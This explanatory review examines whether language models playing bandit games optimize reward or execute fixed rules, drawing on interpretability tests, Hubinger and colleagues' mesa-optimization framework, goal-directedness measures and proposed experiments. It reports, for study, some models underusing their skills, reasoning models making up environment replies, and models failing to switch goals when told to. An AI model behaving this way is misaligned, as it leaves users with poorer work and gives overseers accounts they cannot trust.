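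Finding out what a trained network keeps track of requires looking at its internal state. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) developed a test for this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used recurrent networks, which read the history one round at a time and carry information forward only in a fixed-size memory. Unlike a transformer, such a network can't look back at the list, so it has to do at least part of the estimation as it goes.

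Each network played many 20-round, two-armed bandit games, with new win probabilities in each game, and used reinforcement learning to maximize its reward. Its input included each choice and the resulting reward, but no summary table. After training, it performed almost indistinguishably from the Bayes-optimal agent, which gets the highest possible average reward given how the games are drawn. In a win-or-lose bandit, that agent needs to track only four numbers, the wins and losses of each arm.

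Two agents can earn the same reward by different calculations, so the researchers borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. Suppose that agent N has a memory state $s$, and that new input $x$ changes the state to $g_N(x,s)$ and leads to the output $f_N(x,s)$. Agent M simulates N if there is a translation $\varphi$ from N's states to M's for which

$$\varphi(g_N(x,s)) = g_M(x,\varphi(s)) \quad\text{and}\quad f_N(x,s) = f_M(x,\varphi(s)).$$

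In words, translating before or after an update gives the same state, and both agents then act alike. If each agent simulates the other, they perform the same computation. Real networks never match exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues measured how close they come:

1. The trained network plays, and the Bayes-optimal agent reads the same sequence of choices and rewards.
2. After every round, the researchers record both states. They compress the network's state to as many numbers as the Bayesian state has, keeping the directions in which it varies most.
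3. They train a small separate network to translate one kind of state into the other, and measure the average squared error of the translation.
4. They let the second agent act from the translated states and compare its reward with that of the first. Comparing single choices would be misleading, because several policies can be optimal.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 in the opposite direction, and again with an untrained network as a control.

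The translation from the network to the Bayesian agent worked well, with small errors in both states and rewards. In the opposite direction, the rewards often differed noticeably. The researchers think that the networks store more information than they need. A win, a loss and a win on the same arm leave the Bayesian agent in the same state as a loss followed by two wins, but the network may have a different state for each order. If so, one Bayesian state corresponds to several network states, and there is no way to tell which one is right. In the three-button example, a network with a separate state for every order would have 2,494,800 states where the Bayesian agent has one.

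The control revealed a weakness in the test. In the bandit tasks, even the states of untrained networks could be translated into wins and losses with little error. A large random network sends almost every history to a different state, so the state still contains the information in the list, in scrambled form, and the translating network can do the counting itself.

This weakens the result in the direction that worked. If the translation recovers the correct tally, the Bayesian agent plays optimally from it, and its reward will match that of any network that also plays nearly optimally. The opposite direction is more informative because the trained network has to act from a state built only from the tally, and the match there was imperfect. The networks evidently kept enough information to play well, but the evidence that they condensed it into a tally is weaker.

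The same caution applies to language models, because their prompts contain the whole list. An experimenter who can read an arm's average from a model's activations may have built a decoder that computes the average itself, without learning whether the model uses one. The error signal found in Llama 3 70B, which had no such training, is stronger evidence of use because removing the signal changed the model's choices.

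### Training on predictions as well as rewards

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the test to see whether a different training signal would produce a cleaner tally. Their recurrent network compresses the history into a narrow layer and learns to predict the next observation and reward from it. A second network chooses actions from that layer alone. Only the second network is trained to earn reward, so the summary is learned entirely from prediction. The comparison network has the same layers but learns everything from reward.

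In the two-armed bandit, both versions earned close to the optimal reward, but the predicting network's states matched the Bayesian states better in both directions. The comparison network also had a narrow layer, so that layer alone did not explain the better match. Kuo and colleagues also confirmed that wins and losses can be decoded from the memory of an untrained network.

A cleaner summary made no visible difference to reward in that game, but it did in a harder one with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount identifies the good arm. For example, a reward of 0.3 means the third arm is the good one. The predicting network learned to press the eleventh arm first and then the arm its reward identified. The comparison network also learned to press the eleventh arm first, but it didn't use the information consistently.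 It had trouble inferring from one reward what the other arms pay, which is part of the estimation step.

These are small recurrent networks, and the result may not carry over to language models. The loss that Nie and colleagues used covers only the name of the chosen arm, so Flash never has to predict a reward. If the result does carry over, training a model to predict rewards as well might help it keep an accurate tally. The predictions would also give experimenters an estimate for each arm to check against the list.

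## Does the model optimize, or execute a rule?

A model that reads the table and explores about as well as UCB might be working out which button will bring the most reward, or following a rule that brings reward only because someone designed it to. The choices look alike until the goal or the length of the game changes. They then differ because the rule keeps producing choices that suited the old task.

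### Optimizers and fixed rules

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws this distinction for trained networks. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A system can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, by going through possible designs and picking one that worked.

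Training a network is also a search, in this case through possible weights, and Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network runs its own search, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches by is its mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, so it can differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and researchers could tell which only by testing it in a maze with blue doors.

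Training doesn't always have a reason to produce a search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, whereas chess has too many positions for ready-made rules to cover well. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Training has a total amount $P$ of optimizing effort, and the network will face $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do an amount $x$ of searching costs $f(x)$. The remaining effort goes into ready-made rules, divided among the situations, so each situation gets

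$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If one policy fits every situation ($N = 1$), building a search procedure is worthwhile only if it contributes more than the effort of building it. If $N$ is large, training can prepare the model only a little for each situation, so a much smaller contribution from search is enough to justify it. A plain bandit is close to $N = 1$, since UCB works unchanged in every game. But a language model is trained on an enormous range of texts, and this training could have produced a general search procedure for other purposes that the model also uses on bandits.

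Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. UCB computes a score for each button and takes the highest, which is literally a search over three options. But the score is a formula that someone chose in advance, and UCB never works out what a press will lead to. A planner that calculated the expected total reward of every way of playing the remaining rounds, then took the first step of the best one, would clearly be an optimizer. Hubinger told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define, and mentioned rival approaches such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system if doing so predicts its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues count people as optimizers, but the stricter definition may exclude them, because probably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective function.

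The word "reward" can also mislead with language models, because a line such as "red, reward 1" is text in a prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights unless researchers fine-tune the model on the game, as Schmied and colleagues did. Without such fine-tuning, a model that pursues these rewards does so because it was prompted to, or because of something it learned from other tasks.

### Three explanations for the need for a table

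One interpretation, which could be called the designer reading, is that people did the optimizing and the model reads off an answer. The best argument for it is how much people had done before GPT-4 received the successful prompt. A program had turned the rewards into averages, and the prompt included a hint that the model was a bandit algorithm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had also found this prompt by trying many others and scoring the results.

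But a model's need for statistics is not evidence that it follows a fixed rule. The planner, which does search, needs each arm's record just as UCB and Thompson sampling do. The same table can also support different choices. In the three-button example, Greedy chooses blue and UCB chooses red, and language models given correct statistics have made choices of both kinds.

The reward-seeking reading is that the model pursues high reward but was held back by weak arithmetic. If so, newer models should explore well without help. This is plausible because models have become much better at estimation. GPT-5-mini, for example, identified the highest average from a raw list without error.

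GPT-5-mini's success on the puzzle does not show that it generally aims to maximize reward, however, because the puzzle told it to name the best average. Stronger evidence would be a model that, without being told to, keeps counts and returns to neglected arms while doing so can still increase its total reward. Models have a poor record of acting on such an aim. Gemma2 27B mostly didn't press the button that its own UCB calculation favored. Subtracting 100 from every reward greatly changed how much some models explored, although it makes no difference to an agent that maximizes its total.

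Finding value estimates inside a model wouldn't settle whether it optimizes, either. In one task, Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B predict the moves of Q-learning agents on a grid. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, and some of its internal features tracked the agents' value estimates. Llama had no reward to earn in this task and used the reward information to predict the agents' choices.

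On the whole-system reading, the prompt, the summary and the model form one agent that does the optimizing, so the model itself need not be the optimizer. Several designs fit this description well. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, the trained transformer matches UCB and Thompson sampling if a program samples the arm from the transformer's probabilities instead of taking the most probable arm. This sampling is essential to the exploration, and it happens outside the network.

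Harris and Slivkins also split the work this way for tasks with a huge number of actions, such as finding a title for a scientific abstract. The language model suggests a small set of candidates, and an ordinary bandit algorithm, which can't write titles itself, decides how often to try each one. This worked far better than baselines without a language model. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar division, in which programmers hard-code the search and the network supplies only the objective.

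The whole-system reading applies too broadly. It also counts a spreadsheet that computes UCB's choice, combined with a model that copies out the result, as a system that optimizes. A designer who wants to use the same model in a different agent needs to know which part did the searching. Replacing the model with a line of code, and changing nothing else, would help show this. If the system then performs just as well, the model contributed nothing that a fixed rule couldn't.

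### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured something close to a standing aim. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Task performance can't measure this, because a model may fail for lack of skill. They therefore compare the model with an agent that has the same skills and uses them fully:

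$$\text{GD} = \frac{E[R_\pi] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{E[R_{\pi_c^*}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

Here $E[R_\pi]$ is the model's expected score, $E[R_{\pi_0}]$ is the score of random choices, and $E[R_{\pi_c^*}]$ is the best score possible with the model's skills. A value of 0 means that the model does no better than chance, and 1 means that it makes full use of its skills, however weak they are.

The task closest to a bandit involves noisy measurements. The model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. For an 8-centimeter block that is 0.8 centimeters, about the average difference between neighboring heights when there are five blocks (own calculation). One reading per block can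 therefore easily rank the blocks wrongly, while the average of 16 readings would be off by only about 0.2 centimeters. The model is told in the prompt that repeated measurements improve the estimate.

Everitt and colleagues test how well the model can measure by separately asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size for every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15.0 centimeters, the simulated agent's towers average 17.3, and the model's own average 16.5. The model improves on random pairs by 1.5 centimeters and the simulated agent by 2.3, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65.

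One study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 runs for each number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed in this task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that their shortfall is uncertain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when measuring was the whole task, and most built worse towers than their measuring skill allowed. In a harder version of the task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so.

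Longer prompts did not explain the drop. Several models did fully use their skills in another task, which gave the block heights and asked for two towers as close in height as possible. The models ranked in a similar order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its performance, and telling it that the answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed far below what its measuring skill allowed.

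These results are evidence that weak arithmetic doesn't fully explain poor exploration. The models had shown that they could estimate heights better, and extra measurements didn't lower their score. But the models may have been pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring each block many times. Their study measured only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. They also tried reasoning models, but the results don't cover these because they often made up the environment's replies.

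A high score wouldn't show that a model is an optimizer in Hubinger's sense. An agent could score 1 by following a rule such as "measure every block ten times and stack the two with the highest averages", which involves hardly any search. Although the measure can show that a model leaves its abilities unused, it can't show how a model that uses them makes its choices.

### Habits where nothing is at stake

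If two actions bring the same reward, an optimizer has no reason to prefer either, so any regular preference must have another cause. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested this with two arms, X and Y, that each gave a reward a quarter of the time. DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 almost always chose X first. At the least random setting, Gemini chose X in 61 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 44 points between runs, compared with 18 points for people. The maximum possible with Gemini's average is 49 points (own calculation), so in most runs Gemini must have stayed with one arm nearly all the time.

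Staying with one arm did not reduce the reward here because the arms were equal, but the models did not have that information in advance. When X gave a reward 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent, the models chose X in 95 to 98 percent of rounds. X was also the arm they tended to press first, so the high rate may reflect that habit as well as learning from feedback.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit in gpt-oss-20b, which had to navigate a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67 percent of the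 time.

This habit is mild, since 97 percent of the model's moves were still optimal without the door. But it shows a problem with inferring a goal from behavior, because an observer who saw only the grids with doors couldn't tell whether the model was pursuing only the goal square or keys too. Arghal and colleagues add that a model pursuing the right goal may still fail at a task because it lacks the ability. They therefore argue for looking inside the model as well as at its behavior.

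### Models trained only to predict text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, and nearly all the bandit studies used models with this extra training. The Llama 2 model in the 2024 experiment was a chat version, for example, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave all three models their instructions through a chat interface. If such a model explores when told to, the extra training may be the reason, so the result is little evidence of what text prediction alone produces.

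A base model given a list of presses and rewards predicts how the list continues. If the player has been pressing blue all along, the most likely next line may well be another press of blue, whatever the rewards were. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behavior might require something like human judgment inside the model, including motives for choosing one option over another. A base model might then contain a search that it uses to imitate players, without having any aim of its own in the game.

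Predicting players well doesn't guarantee playing well. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) examined Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. The test was a game with two arms that win 80 and 20 percent of the time and swap these probabilities after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's next choice from that learner's history better than the ordinary Llama model did. When it played by itself, it reacted less to the swap, and in some runs it kept pressing the arm that had become worse.

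Someone who always predicts that a player will repeat the last choice will be right most of the time, even about a player who adapts to the swap, because the player changes arms only occasionally. But an agent that chooses by the same rule never adapts, because it always repeats its last choice.

Direct comparisons between base and tuned models are rare. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) has the closest one for bandits. It tested 35 language models on seven experiments from psychology. The base model LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version performed about equally well overall, but in the bandit game the chat version showed more random exploration than people do, while the base version explored little. Further training may therefore change how a model explores without changing its score much, though this evidence comes from only one pair of models.

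Namazova and colleagues also compared Centaur with Llama 3.1, but they describe the comparison models as base models in the main text and as instruction-tuned in the supplement. Outside bandit tasks, *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Instruct in two-player games with a dominant action (one that pays more whatever the other player does). The average preference for the standard choice was 0.65 for Qwen2.5 and 0.97 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. If Qwen2.5 is the base model, as the names suggest, much of the apparent pursuit of payoffs came from later training.

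### Four experiments

Bandit scores alone can't distinguish between the three readings, but some changes to the task could. The table lists the expected result under each reading.

| Change | Designer reading | Reward-seeking reading | Whole-system reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same table, but the model must minimize reward or hit a target | the model keeps using the old rule or just reverses it, and misses the target | it adapts if its aim comes from the prompt, and drifts back to high reward if reward itself is the aim | the agent succeeds only if the computed numbers suit the new goal |
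| More or fewer rounds left | no change | more exploration early, less near the end | a change only if some part of the system uses the number of rounds |
| False table beside a true raw list | the model follows the table | it checks the list, if it can, and follows it | performance is only as good as the table, unless some part of the system checks it |
| Raised internal value of one arm | little effect | the model chooses that arm more often | less effect than a change to the table or to the program that draws the arm |

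Changing the goal from maximizing reward to minimizing it is easy, but a single choice may not show the effect. A UCB-like rule for minimizing reward would subtract the bonus from the average and pick the button with the lowest result. In the three-button example, with C = 1, the results are 0.26 for blue, 0.00 for green and −0.21 for red, so the rule picks red. UCB also picks red when maximizing reward. Under either goal, the agent first has to learn more about red, and its choices differ only later.

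Aiming for an exact total is more demanding, because the best button to press depends on how many wins the agent still needs. The three buttons have produced 7 wins in 12 rounds, so to finish with exactly 50 wins in 100 rounds, the agent needs 43 wins in the remaining 88. A rule that scores each button from its own record can't account for this, even though the table contains all the necessary numbers.

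No published bandit study seems to have tried either version. The nearest experiment is in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where an agent spent 15 steps maximizing profit and was then told to minimize emissions for 10 steps. Models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in standard mode consistently failed to switch. Behavior between these two extremes was very rare.

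The immediate switches fit a model that optimizes the goal stated in the prompt, but a model with a ready-made rule for each goal would switch just as fast. The failures to switch are also ambiguous, because the models may have kept pursuing the old goal or continued the pattern of their earlier actions. A bandit task that presents the history as a table would remove most of that pattern, since the table shows totals and not the sequence of choices.

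A planner's best choice can depend on how many rounds remain. Suppose blue is known to win with probability 0.6, but nobody has ever pressed red, and its win probability could be anything from 0 to 1. With one round left, the planner presses blue, because red's expected payoff is only 0.5. With three rounds left, always pressing blue is still better, with 1.80 expected wins against 1.78 for trying red first and then playing optimally. With four rounds left, trying red first is better, by 2.43 to 2.40 (own calculation). If the first press of red loses, the planner switches to blue. If it wins, the planner presses red again, and switches to blue if that second press loses.

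The planner therefore changes its choice between three and four remaining rounds. UCB tries red in every case, and Thompson sampling presses red 40 percent of the time however many rounds remain. A model that ignores the number of rounds is not planning, but responding to it doesn't prove that a model is planning, because it might have learned a rule of thumb about exploring early.

Researchers have done this experiment, though without a table. In the horizon task from psychology, the player sees four rewards from two options and then has either one free choice or six. People choose the worse-looking option more often when they have six choices. *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities* (2023) ran the task on language models with several temperatures and prompts, including chain-of-thought prompts for exploring and for exploiting.

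*CogBench* also uses this task as its bandit game. There, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that almost all the well-known models they examined scored higher than people while exploring less. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur also missed the effect of the number of choices, although its training data included this task.

These results fit a fixed rule better than planning. But if models that hardly explore can outscore people, the task offers little reward for exploring. The models in *CogBench* are also from 2023 or earlier. A much more informative test would give a current reasoning model a table and a game long enough for exploring to raise its score.

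In the false-table experiment, the prompt contains the true raw list and a table that contradicts it. For the three-button example, the table might give red an average of 0.90 over ten plays, although the list shows only two presses of red, one of them a loss. A model that follows the table presses red with confidence, while one that checks the list would detect the conflict within twelve lines.

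An agent that pursues reward may reasonably trust a table that has been right so far, so trusting it doesn't prove that the model follows a fixed rule. The experiment is more informative if the errors greatly reduce reward and are easy to detect, and if the researchers test whether the model can find them when asked. A model that finds the errors when asked but follows the false table during play is able to detect them but doesn't use that ability when choosing actions.

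No bandit study appears to have done this. Harris and Slivkins came closest by presenting averages over groups of similar contexts as if they were the raw history. But those averages were correct, and the prompt did not include the actual history to compare them with.

The most direct test would be to find the activations that represent an arm's value, raise them, and check whether the model chooses that arm more often. Nobody seems to have done this in a bandit task. Demircan and colleagues intervened on an error signal, not on the values. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) intervened on a bandit agent's activations, but to change how uncertain the agent was about its choice.

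In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on two other tasks, navigating a partly hidden grid and shopping on a simulated website. They trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of activations, to rank the possible actions by value. In the grid, a move's value depended on how far it left the agent from the goal, judging by what the agent had seen so far.

| Share of decisions | Grid | Shopping |
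| --- | --- | --- |
| Readout right, model's choice wrong | 34–58% | 40–44% |
| Readout wrong, model's choice right | 0.1–1.8% | 8–13% |

The ranges cover two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and gpt-oss-20b. All three models often chose a worse action while their activations contained enough information to identify a better one. The readout itself might do part of the calculation, as in Mikulik and colleagues' test on untrained networks. But it ranked moves correctly even when the direct route was blocked and distance to the goal alone would have been misleading.

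Pushing the activations along the readout's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues then learned a different push, based on how the activations naturally change when the values of the actions change. This changed the choices more reliably, especially in later layers, and in the shopping task it raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.36 to 0.45. For the grid, though, they learned the push from pairs of maps that differed in whether a square was blocked, so it may have altered how the model represented the obstacle rather than the value of the move.

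Two studies of strategic games found weak effects as well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) changed a model's internal beliefs about its opponent. In repeated games, the model's strategy then moved closer to the one that fitted the new belief in about 70 percent of trials. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* pushed activations along a direction associated with incentives, which shifted choices only weakly and only in some games. In two of the three models, the effect was strongest where the incentive alone determined the preferred action.

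These results are some evidence against the reward-seeking reading. If the models chose actions by comparing internal values, changing those values should strongly change their choices. However, the researchers may have changed the wrong activations. A strong effect wouldn't prove that the model is an optimizer either, because UCB, which follows a fixed rule, also picks an arm more often if someone raises its stored average.

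A better test would combine this intervention with the reversed goal, raising green's internal value once when the model's goal is to earn reward and once when its goal is to avoid reward. If the activations only push the model towards pressing green, it should press green more often in both cases. If they represent green's value and the model uses that value to pursue its current goal, it should press green more often in the first case and less often in the second.
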